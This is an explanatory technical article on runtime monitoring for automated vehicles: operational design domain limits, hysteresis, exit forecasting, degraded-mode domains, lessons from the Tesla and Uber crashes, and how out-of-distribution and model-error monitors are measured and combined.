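The basic output of an ODD monitor is "inside" or "outside", so it is the same for a dry road as for rain just below the limit. Other measures describe how close the car is to an exit and how well the monitor performs over time. Suppose the rainfall limit is 5 mm per hour, the current reading is 3 mm per hour, and the rain is increasing by 0.5 mm per hour every minute. Suppose also that a test fleet drives for 1,000 hours, during which conditions leave the ODD 200 times. The monitor detects 190 of these exits and gives 60 false warnings.

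| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inside or outside | Is 3 at most 5? | Inside |
| Margin to the limit | 5 − 3 | 2 mm per hour |
| Predicted time to exit | 2 ÷ 0.5 | 4 minutes |
| Exits per hour of operation | 200 ÷ 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Missed exits | 10 ÷ 200 | 5% of real exits |
| False alarms | 60 ÷ 1,000 | 0.06 per hour |

The time to exit is usually more informative than the margin, because even a large margin can disappear quickly in a cloudburst. The time to exit also allows comparisons between attributes measured in different units, such as rain in millimetres and visibility in metres.

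In this example, 60 of the 250 warnings, or 24%, are false alarms, even though a false alarm occurs only about once every 17 hours. A driver who finds so many warnings pointless may start to ignore them.

Missed exits are difficult to count because the monitor has no record of them. The manufacturer needs independent evidence, such as readings from roadside weather stations or labels that people add to recorded video. Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often trucks in service fail to detect heavy snowfall. If the rate is too high, the manufacturer might change the sensors or narrow the ODD. Loba and colleagues also suggest tracking how often a minimal risk manoeuvre, once triggered, achieves a minimal risk condition.

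A machine that fails to detect that it has left its domain may not run into trouble immediately. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe a car that can still drive after an undetected exit but may no longer be able to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. If a component then fails, whether the car stops safely could depend on luck. A monitor could therefore miss exits dangerously often for a long time before the problem appears in crash statistics.

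### Different limits for leaving and re-entering

Rain intensity fluctuates. Suppose a car's ODD has a single limit of 5 mm of rain per hour, and successive readings are 4.8, 5.1, 4.9, 5.2 and 4.7. The car leaves its ODD twice and re-enters it twice, and each exit could trigger another takeover request. Brettin and colleagues warn that this rapid switching can happen wherever an ODD has a sharp numerical limit, and they leave the remedy to future work.

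The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means using different limits for leaving and re-entering. If the car leaves the ODD above 5 mm per hour and re-enters it below 4, the monitor's state at time $t$, for a rainfall reading $r_t$, is

$$
\text{state}_t =
\begin{cases}
\text{outside} & \text{if } r_t > 5,\\
\text{inside} & \text{if } r_t < 4,\\
\text{state}_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

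With the same readings, the car now exits once, at 5.1, and re-enters once, at 3.9. This is more stable, but the driver has to drive manually for a while in rain that the ODD permits. Raising the exit limit to 6 would also reduce the switching, but the car would then drive itself in rain that the ODD excludes.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, use hysteresis to stabilise a light that turns green above 50% and red below it. They caution that this may not always be possible in more complex systems. Hysteresis works well for a condition with one number and one limit, like rainfall, but the second limit it requires is less obvious for "unusual traffic".

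It can also help to have the monitor declare an exit only after a condition has lasted for a few seconds. As Brettin and colleagues read SAE International's J3016, an ADS may continue briefly after a rapid change such as obscured lane lines, and this need not count as an ODD exit. A short delay is reasonable when the lane lines disappear for 20 metres, but it is dangerous when the road turns to ice.

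### Warning before the exit

Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, propose forecasting when the car will leave the ODD; a monitor that triggers only when the rain reaches the limit gives the driver no notice. They sort the ODD variables into three blocks, covering the road environment, the behaviour of the automated system (such as its speed) and the state of the vehicle (such as its tyre pressure). The car combines the current values into a list $G_t$, and the ODD is the set $\mathcal{G}$ of permitted lists.

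The forecast has to allow for the fact that readings are imperfect. The model therefore separates the readings $G_t$ from the true conditions $F_t$, which the car cannot observe directly. In its simplest form,

$$G_t = F_t + V_t, \qquad F_t = F_{t-1} + W_t,$$

where $V_t$ is measurement error and $W_t$ is the random change in the conditions since the previous step. From all the data $D_t$ collected so far, the car calculates a probability distribution for the readings $k$ steps ahead, and from that the probability of being outside the ODD at that time:

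$$p = \Pr(G_{t+k} \notin \mathcal{G} \mid D_t).$$

The car issues a standard warning when $p$ passes one threshold and a critical warning when it passes a higher one. It can also alert the driver when a new reading was very unlikely under the previous forecast, which might happen when a lorry throws up heavy spray.

The simplest model has no trend. Given a reading of 3 mm per hour, its best forecast for two minutes later would still be about 3, even if the rain had been getting heavier for ten minutes. The rain example needs a forecast that includes the trend. If the rain keeps increasing by 0.5 mm per hour every minute, the best forecast two minutes ahead is $\mu = r_t + 1$. If the forecast error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, the exit probability is

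$$p = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{5-\mu}{0.8}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With illustrative thresholds of 10% for the standard warning and 30% for the critical one, the results are as follows.

| Time | Reading (mm per hour) | Forecast for two minutes later | Exit probability | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.0 | 4.0 | 11% | Standard |
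| After 1 minute | 3.5 | 4.5 | 27% | Standard |
| After 2 minutes | 4.0 | 5.0 | 50% | Critical |

If the car recalculates continuously, the probability passes 30% after about 1 minute 10 seconds. The rain should reach the limit after four minutes, so the critical warning gives the driver nearly three minutes to prepare.

A less accurate forecast leads to earlier warnings. If the standard deviation were 1.6 instead of 0.8, the exit probability would already be 27% at the start. The extra caution is sensible, but it causes more false alarms. Even with accurate probabilities, a forecast of 11% is followed by excessive rain only about one time in nine. That is acceptable for a dashboard light, but a driver would soon tire of takeover requests that were right so rarely.

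The formula also applies only to the moment two minutes ahead, so a shower that exceeded the limit after one minute and fell back below it before the second would not count. A cautious designer would calculate the probability of an exit at any time within the two minutes, which is at least as high.

Ríos Insua and colleagues give a typical planning horizon of ten half-second steps, or five seconds. This is useful for avoiding an obstacle, but it is half the minimum wait in Regulation No. 157 before an unanswered takeover request leads to a stop. They advise that the horizon cover at least the driver's reaction time plus a safety buffer, so slow changes such as weather can and should be forecast further ahead.

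When a forecast is critical, the car in their system compares the expected utility of automated and manual driving before deciding whether to request a takeover. This utility score can include safety, comfort and travel time, and the comparison uses the car's estimate of whether the driver is distracted. If manual driving scores higher, the car asks the driver to take over. If automated driving scores higher even though the car is about to leave its ODD, the car enters an emergency mode and stops. The car also assesses how well the driver performs after taking over, and may stop if the performance is poor.

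They tested a simplified version in 1,000 simulated trips along a road of 1,000 cells, some of which contained rocks or puddles. Every crash happened while a distracted driver was in control. When they changed the thresholds so that the car handed over less readily, drivers spent less time in control, and crashes and skids fell substantially. This supports taking the driver's state into account, but the assumptions largely determined who would crash. The simulated car detects every rock three cells ahead and moves at most three cells per time step. A distracted driver can move four cells per step, notices rocks only two cells ahead and reacts one step late. The decision rule works as intended in the simulation, but measuring how often a takeover makes matters worse would require real driving data.

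### What a safety margin costs

A forecast is one way to gain time. A simpler way is to place the alarm some distance inside the limit. The earlier example of a 4 mm limit for a car that drives well in up to 5 mm of rain used the margin to cover the driver's response. Measurement error calls for a margin too. Suppose the rain sensor's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm per hour. To catch 95% of cases in which the true rainfall is exactly 5, the alarm must be set at

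$$5 - 1.645 \times 0.5 \approx 4.2 \text{ mm per hour}.$$

When rain increases slowly, this matters more than the driver's response time. If rainfall intensifies by 0.5 mm per hour each minute, it rises by less than 0.1 mm per hour during a ten-second wait. In a cloudburst, the driver's response time could matter more.

The margin reduces availability, the share of driving time in which the feature works. If rainfall on a route is between 4.2 and 5 mm per hour for 1% of the time, the feature is unavailable for roughly that 1%. Similar margins on five attributes could remove up to 5% of driving time, and the feature would interrupt the driver more often. A better sensor allows a smaller margin. With a standard deviation of 0.2 mm per hour, the alarm could go off at about 4.7 mm per hour.

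Larwood and colleagues suggest creating a margin by extending the ODD beyond the conditions in which people expect to use the system. This requires more engineering and testing by the manufacturer but avoids reducing the system's availability. They also suggest notifying the operator near the edge of the ODD, but concede that the edge may be difficult to detect and that how to validate an ODD remains an open research question.

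A car may need to drive more cautiously while still inside its ODD. Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs* considers a car that is following another on a motorway when it starts to rain. German learner drivers are taught that their following distance in metres should be half their speed in km/h, which is 65 metres at 130 km/h. If the wet road requires 90 metres, the car is 25 metres too close. It would need 18 seconds to open the gap by driving 5 km/h slower than the car ahead. Fraunhofer proposes limits on how long this recovery may take and on how much braking capacity the car must have in the meantime. A car that cannot meet these limits performs a minimal risk manoeuvre.

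### Shrinking the domain after a fault

The ODD in these examples stays fixed while the conditions change. But a component failure changes what the car can handle, so limits that were safe before a sensor failed may be too generous afterward. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, a 2018 University of Waterloo thesis, Colwell proposes that the car should reduce its working copy of the ODD to match its remaining capabilities, and calls the result a Restricted Operational Domain.

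*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitoring system for a car. Its health monitors report on the car's components, and its manager uses these reports to work out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the car is operating within those restrictions. The system's supervisor then selects the operating mode, which may be an emergency manoeuvre.

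For instance, a fault might reduce a car's detection range from 200 metres to 100. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², the motorway car needs about 166 metres to stop from 130 km/h, so it could no longer stop within its detection range. From 90 km/h it needs about 88 metres, so the manager could lower the speed limit in the ODD to 90 km/h, and the car could slow down and continue without a takeover request.

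This only works if the health monitors detect the fault. Nolte and colleagues also point out that Colwell and his co-workers left some of the integration with the driving software to future work. Nolte's group thinks a car needs to adapt its driving decisions to its remaining abilities and may also need a separate fallback layer, because planning a manoeuvre takes seconds and critical errors require a much faster reaction.

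*Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024), from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, presents a similar idea, an "adaptive ODD". It distinguishes a car's capability from its ODD and illustrates both with braking force.

| State of the brakes | Capability | ODD in use |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0 to 3 kN | 0 to 2 kN |
| Mildly impaired | 0 to 2.3 kN | 0 to 2 kN |
| Severely impaired | 0 to 1.5 kN | 0 to 0.98 kN |

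The healthy car has 1 kN in reserve, which reduces its availability. A mild fault uses up part of the reserve but leaves the ODD unchanged, so the car keeps running. Mut and colleagues call this resilience. A severe fault reduces the car's capability below what the original ODD requires, so the car adopts a smaller ODD with a new reserve.

They state that the maximum speed should fall in proportion to the loss of braking force. Their formula, in which braking distance is $v^2/2a$, implies a smaller reduction. If the braking force halves, cutting the speed by about 29% keeps the braking distance the same. Halving the speed would be safe but would reduce availability more than necessary. In their simulation, they limited an impaired car to 5 m/s in one run and 2 m/s in another. The car avoided collisions in both runs but reached its destination in only one.

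Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) argue in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that the hardware a car needs depends on whether it must continue in a degraded mode after a fault or only come to a safe stop, so this has to be settled before the car is built. A manufacturer that wants the car to keep operating within a smaller ODD may have to pay for sensors that a stop-only car could do without. In their case study, which used a synthetic car and synthetic costs, the best design cost 5.55% less than the reference while still meeting the safety requirements.

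Brettin and colleagues apply similar reasoning to remote driving. An automated car that reaches roadworks outside its ODD might call a remote operator, who steers it through over a mobile network. If the connection fails halfway, the operator loses control and the ADS is in conditions it was not designed for. Braking in a straight line is a poor response, because their earlier simulations suggested that a following car could well hit it from behind. They therefore propose to allow remote driving only where the car can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre without the connection, using a system dedicated to that task. Unlike Colwell's car, which shrinks its domain after a fault, this car has a domain set in advance to allow for the worst fault happening at any time. The drawback is that the dedicated system must cope with the same roadworks that the ADS could not handle, although stopping there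 should be easier than driving through.

### Tesla's Autopilot and the limit in the manual

All of these methods rely on the machine to enforce its limits. Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, shows what can happen when the machine does not. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot struck a lorry that was crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the car's driver died. Tesla's guidance reserved the steering function for limited-access roads, which have no such crossings, but the car let the driver use it on this highway.

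In its investigation report, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems and a Tractor-Semitrailer Truck Near Williston, Florida* (2017), the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards that limit automated vehicle control systems to the conditions they were designed for. The board can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations. According to the board, the other five carmakers had replied by February 2020, but Tesla had not.

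In a very similar crash on 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, again killing the driver. In its 2020 report, the board listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions as a contributing factor. It also criticised NHTSA for not developing a way to check carmakers' safeguards. Tesla maintained that ODD limits do not apply to Level 2 systems, because the driver decides where to use them.

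The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for staying inside the ODD, as Tesla said, but SAE International still assigns Level 2 features a limited ODD. Drivers are also unreliable monitors, for the reasons Cho identified. A satellite position and a map are enough to identify most limited-access roads, so detection was not hard in this case. General Motors' Super Cruise, which went on sale in 2017, works only on roads in its map.

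After an NHTSA investigation, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States in December 2023 for a software update. The update made warnings more prominent and added checks for drivers who use the steering function away from controlled-access highways, but it did not limit the function to those highways. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked, citing crashes in updated cars. The agency also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

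## How can a machine notice that its learned model is out of its depth?

Tesla's Autopilot had a written limit that the car did not enforce, but even a car that enforced every written limit could still drive badly, because an ODD and a learned model categorise conditions differently. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) argues that people describe a domain in human terms such as road layout, signs and weather, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers. The conditions the network can handle depend on patterns in those numbers, which may not correspond to anything in an ODD taxonomy. In the paper's example, a widely used object detector labelled street art on a building as a bus. Like the misidentified trailer, this error could happen well inside an ODD.

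Operating limits work well for ordinary equipment because engineers can build a component for a stated temperature range and a simple sensor can detect when it leaves that range. A human operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers did. Neither condition holds for a neural network. Fog and rain are difficult for people, but other conditions may cause an image classifier more trouble.

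### A crash inside the written domain

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental ADS struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber allowed testing in the area at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads other than highways, in any light and in most weather. The car was travelling at just under 45 mph on a mapped route, and the road was dry and had street lighting. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. An ODD monitor that checked Uber's written limits would not have raised an alarm, and neither would a hardware self-test.

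The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her.

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
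| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever Uber's system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it did not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then suppressed braking for one second because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. It alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

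The mismatch between a human ODD and a model's real domain, which Ryan and McDermid use the crash to illustrate, is only part of the explanation. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers chose that design and the rule that discarded her earlier positions. Uber later ran the crash data through revised software and reported that it would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than four seconds before impact. If Uber's simulation is right, better engineering could have prevented the crash without a model monitor.

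Still, a monitor could have used the changing labels as a warning sign. If it had kept each object's history and raised an alarm after three changes of class within two seconds, the alarm would have come between 3.8 and 2.6 seconds before the impact. Whether such a rule is practical depends on how often bushes and bins would also trigger it.

Ryan and McDermid argue that a tighter ODD or more training data would "plug a few more holes" and might create false confidence. They propose that engineers examine the trained model to discover its actual domain, then look for gaps between that domain and the human description. If a gap is dangerous, another part of the system might cover it, and engineers would retrain the model only if nothing else worked better. They would also have to translate the model's internal numbers into terms a safety analyst can use. Ryan and McDermid report no experiment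 and say they are "unsure how feasible such an approach would be".

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a similar check for aircraft, based on the internal features that a model relies on to produce its output. If those features are absent for a new image, the system discards the prediction, even if the image looks normal and confidence is high. This could catch errors that other checks miss, but only after researchers have worked out which features matter.

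### What a model monitor can measure

Most model monitors can be built with less understanding of the model. They calculate a score for each input and compare it with a limit, but none of these scores directly measures the probability that the model is wrong.

The cheapest score comes from the model's own output. A classifier produces a number $z_k$, called a logit, for each class it knows. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

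$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The monitor raises an alarm if the largest $p_k$ is below a limit such as 0.8. Suppose a model's only classes are car, lorry and bus, and an oddly shaped trailer produces logits of 4, 1 and 0. The model's confidence in "car" is 94%, so there is no alarm. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 would also give 94%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, even though the lower values may indicate that the trailer matches none of the classes. The energy score, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, does distinguish the two cases, since it is about −4.1 in the first and 5.9 in the second.

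Confidence scores are even less useful when a model misses an object completely. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) point out in *TRIM* that a detector which overlooks a pedestrian may produce no candidate detection, so there is no low confidence score to notice.

Engineers can also train several models for the same task and measure how much they disagree. If model $m$ gives probability $p_m$ that an object is a pedestrian, and the mean over $M$ models is $\bar p$, a simple measure of disagreement is

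$$d = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(p_m-\bar p)^2}.$$

Five models with outputs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.20 have a mean of 0.70 and a disagreement, measured as standard deviation, of 0.28. Five models that all output 0.70 have the same mean but no disagreement. Running five models takes about five times as much computation, and models trained on the same data may all make the same mistake.

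Conformal prediction produces a list of plausible classes instead of a single answer. Engineers set aside $n$ labelled examples and calculate $s_i = 1 - p_{\text{true}}$ for each, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the model's probability for the correct class. They sort these scores from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the limit $q$. For a new input, the list contains every class $k$ whose probability $p_k$ satisfies $1-p_k \le q$. If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, the list includes the correct class with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

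With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the list includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. If a model gives 50% to pedestrian, 40% to cyclist and 10% to road sign, the list contains two classes, and the monitor could raise an alarm. Some household robots use the same method to decide when to ask a person for help. But the guarantee no longer holds for an input unlike the examples. The trailer classified as a car with 94% confidence would produce a one-item list and no alarm.

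A different approach is to check whether the input resembles the training data. An input that does not is "out of distribution". Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, use a large pretrained network to convert each image into a list of numbers, or feature vector. Their simplest score compares the new image's vector $f^*$ with the average vector $\bar f$ of the training images:

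$$c = \frac{f^* \cdot \bar f}{\lVert f^*\rVert\,\lVert\bar f\rVert}.$$

A low score means the image is unfamiliar. But an average can be misleading. If half the training images show daylight and half show night, an image taken at dusk might be closest to the average despite resembling neither group. More elaborate versions measure the distance to the nearest training images, or estimate how densely the training data fill each part of the feature space.

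An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress training images and then rebuild them, gives another measure of familiarity. If $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version of image $x$, the score is the reconstruction error, $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$. Unfamiliar images should have larger errors, but a plain grey object may be easy to rebuild even if none appeared in the training images, while a familiar tree with thousands of leaves may be difficult.

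SafeML compares a group of recent inputs with the training data. For a feature such as brightness, let $F_{\text{train}}(b)$ be the share of training images with brightness at most $b$, and $F_{\text{recent}}(b)$ the share of recent images. One of the distances that SafeML can use, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between them:

$$D = \max_b \left|F_{\text{train}}(b)-F_{\text{recent}}(b)\right|.$$

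If 10% of the training images but 60% of the recent ones are darker than a certain level, the distance between the two sets is at least 0.5. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) describe a procedure in which the system collects more data when the distance is slightly above a limit, and an operator can intervene when it is much larger. They calculate how many samples the comparison needs, and base the initial limit on the distance between the training data and inputs that the model misclassified in testing. In their driving simulation, misclassified inputs were further from the training data than correctly classified ones. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the method to quantum machine learning, still calls choosing the limit a challenge.

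SafeML is slow because it needs a group of inputs. At ten images per second, a car that needs 100 images must wait ten seconds to fill its buffer. That is fast enough to detect a camera lens gradually getting dirty, but a trailer that appears in only a few of the images will barely change the distance.

Finally, a monitor can compare sensors. Suppose a camera-based model estimates that an object is $d_c$ metres away and the lidar measures $d_l$. If their typical errors are $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_l$, and are independent, the monitor could raise an alarm when

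$$\frac{|d_c-d_l|}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_l^2}} > 3.$$

With estimates of 40 and 52 metres and errors of 2 and 0.5 metres, the ratio is 5.8, so one of the estimates is probably wrong, but the check does not show which. It also fails if both sensors miss the object, as could happen in heavy spray. Yatbaz and colleagues note that adding sensors purely for monitoring is not always worth the cost.

### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

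*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts these methods by what they are meant to detect. Besides ODD monitors, it describes out-of-distribution monitors, which check for unfamiliar inputs, and out-of-model-scope monitors, which check for signs that the model's output is wrong. Softmax confidence, ensembles and any distance calculated from the model's internal features belong in the model-scope category. Researchers often call such methods out-of-distribution detectors, but an unusual internal value could come from an unfamiliar image or from a model error on a familiar one.

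Distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from errors is useful because the two do not always occur together. A model may correctly handle an image unlike anything in its training data and then fail on an ordinary one. An out-of-distribution monitor can only warn about the unfamiliar image, so it would miss the error.

The paper tests one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The researchers trained the model on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all within the ODD. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against a standard approach path. The out-of-distribution monitor measures brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the quantity of edges, and rejects an image with an extreme value for any of these. The model-scope monitor records the range of values in the model's last layer during correct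 detections and rejects outputs outside that range.

They then tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and the model made an error on 20.2% of them. The first three columns of results are shares of all test images, and the last is calculated from them by division.

| Monitor | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among rejected images |
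|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | n/a |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but unnecessarily rejected almost a third of all images. The paper concludes that this leaves the system available too rarely for safety-critical use.

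The last column is more discouraging. Images rejected at random would have an error rate of about 20%, so the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors were only slightly better than chance at finding errors. The model-scope monitor did nearly twice as well as chance. The paper's evidence that the monitors are complementary is weak. Their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains, but the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors together caught errors on 7.4% of images, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 7.0%.

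These results are also a rare measurement of the mismatch that Ryan and McDermid describe. The model was wrong on about 22% of images outside the ODD and 20% of those inside it, so crossing the written boundary made little difference to its error rate. But the ODD monitor could check only position and angles, because the synthetic images came with no weather data. A boundary based on fog or darkness might have mattered more.

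In a second test, the researchers added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the images. With the mildest noise, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting nearly every image. With the strongest noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the model-scope monitor caught fewer than 6% of those errors. That monitor depends on the model's internal values, which the noise also disrupts. This result supports the paper's recommendation to filter out obviously abnormal images before they reach the model.

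### How well do monitors perform?

Most studies report two other measures. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen bad input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC summarizes performance across all limits, so it does not show how a monitor performs at the limit a car uses.

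FPR95 does use one limit. Researchers choose one class of inputs as "positive" and set the limit so that the monitor correctly identifies 95% of that class. FPR95 is the share of the other class that the monitor then wrongly counts as positive, so its meaning depends on which class is positive.

Keser and colleagues treat familiar images as positive, so an FPR95 of 0.16 means that the monitor misses 16% of unfamiliar images while giving false alarms on 5% of familiar ones. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), which is about arc welding, uses the same convention and describes the 95% limit as arbitrary. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes unfamiliar pixels the positive class, so 0.16 would mean that the monitor gives false alarms on 16% of familiar pixels and misses 5% of unfamiliar ones. Yatbaz and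 colleagues make errors the positive class, so their figure also counts false alarms. A reader who compares the numbers without checking the convention could confuse missed warnings with false alarms.

Keser and colleagues used street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset as their familiar images. They tested whether monitors could detect unexpected objects on the road and changes in the weather.

| Monitor | Road hazards: AUROC | Road hazards: FPR95 | Dense synthetic fog: AUROC | Dense synthetic fog: FPR95 |
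|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of features from a large pretrained network | 0.95 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Distance to nearest training images | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Entropy of the model's output | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Energy score | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The energy score did no better than chance here, although in theory it should be more informative than softmax confidence. The best monitor used features from Grounding DINO, a network trained on much more varied data than the driving model was. It detected all the synthetic images with raindrops on the lens but did less well in subtle conditions, missing 35% of real rainy scenes and 36% of images with light synthetic fog.

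Their results also show that AUROC can hide differences that matter on the road. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 for both real road hazards and objects digitally inserted into images, but it missed 23% of the images with real hazards and 53% of those with inserted objects. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a comparison of detectors for systems that learn by trial and error, similarly found that some detectors with useful AUROC scores for particular anomalies performed poorly at a fixed limit.

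Detecting unfamiliar images only partly substitutes for detecting errors. Keser and colleagues ran models trained on Cityscapes on street scenes from India and used the monitor to keep only the most familiar quarter of the images. For one model, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 43.6% to 49.4%. The monitor did identify harder images, but discarding three-quarters of the data raised the overlap by less than six percentage points.

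Yatbaz and colleagues used a monitor, TRIM, to estimate directly whether a lidar-based object detector has missed something. TRIM bases its estimate on a summary of the detector's internal values over four frames. They labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead of the car. Their test set had 6,019 frames from the nuScenes driving dataset, with errors in 15% of them.

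| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Distance to nearest error-free training frames | 0.617 | 87.4% |
| TRIM, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

Confidence did worse than chance, probably because crowded scenes give the detector more objects to miss, but also more to identify with high confidence. TRIM was the best of the four, yet when it caught 95% of errors, only about 18% of its alarms were correct, compared with 15% for an alarm on every frame. If TRIM had to catch only half of the errors, it would still give false alarms on 24% of good frames. Yatbaz and colleagues recommend it as one source of evidence among several and say that it should not raise alarms alone.

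The two studies used different datasets, models and conventions, so their scores can't be used to rank the monitors directly. Still, the gap suggests that detecting thick fog is much easier than detecting that the model has missed a cyclist on a clear day, and a car needs to do both.

### From a score to a takeover request

The simplest trigger is a single threshold. *AURA* (2026), a system for navigating city streets, projects its planned path onto the camera image and uses a separate model to mark obstacles and walls. If they cover more than 10% of the path, it flags the frame as needing a takeover. The rule is easy to understand, but it depends on the separate model marking obstacles correctly.

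A false-alarm rate that seems low for one frame can be far too high for a journey. A monitor that checks ten frames per second and gives a false alarm on 5% of good frames produces 1,800 false alarms per hour. Requiring an alarm to persist across frames reduces this number. Suppose the monitor also catches 70% of bad frames, and its mistakes are independent from one frame to the next.

| Rule | Chance of triggering in good conditions | Chance of triggering when the model is failing |
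|---|---|---|
| Alarm on one frame | 5% | 70% |
| Alarm on three frames in a row | 0.01% | 34% |
| Alarm on at least three of five frames | 0.1% | 84% |

The three-of-five rule looks best in this calculation, but consecutive frames are rarely independent. A shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably still be there in the next. Using four frames instead of one raised TRIM's AUROC by only 0.018, which suggests that extra frames help less than the calculation implies.

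Waiting also uses up time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its software keeps tracking the vehicle through eight consecutive missed detections and loses it on the ninth. Five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, this takes 1.4 seconds, so a rule that waits for five frames uses more than a third of the available time. A single missed frame is harmless here because the tracker covers it. Ryan and McDermid similarly ask whether a system can tolerate a brief departure from the model's real domain, or even fairly frequent ones.

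The car then has to combine the model monitor with its ODD monitor. In the landing experiment, the ODD monitor first checks the conditions, then the out-of-distribution monitor checks the image, and the model-scope monitor checks the output after the model has run. Any one of them can reject an image, so their false alarms add up. Requiring two monitors to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would miss the trailer on a clear day, when only the model monitor could react. A car could instead make its model monitor more sensitive near the edge of the ODD, for instance when rainfall reaches 4 mm per hour and the limit is 5. None of these experiments tested this.

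The combined alarm can lead to responses other than an immediate takeover request. AURA can carry out the planned action, adjust it to follow the person's instructions, or hand over completely. For robot arms, *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) leaves the decision to the operator and suggests an out-of-distribution score as extra information. This approach works only if the operator is already watching. A Level 3 driver may not be, so the car has to decide when to interrupt.

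Engineers also have to repeat much of this work whenever they retrain the model. The new model can fail on different inputs even if the written ODD stays the same, and a monitor that uses the model's internal values will need new limits.

A model monitor usually gives less notice than an ODD monitor. A car may be able to forecast heavy rain several minutes ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues tested predictions of missed objects up to 2.5 seconds ahead, and AUROC fell to 0.668 at that limit. They caution that some of this apparent predictive ability may come from errors that had already begun and then continued.

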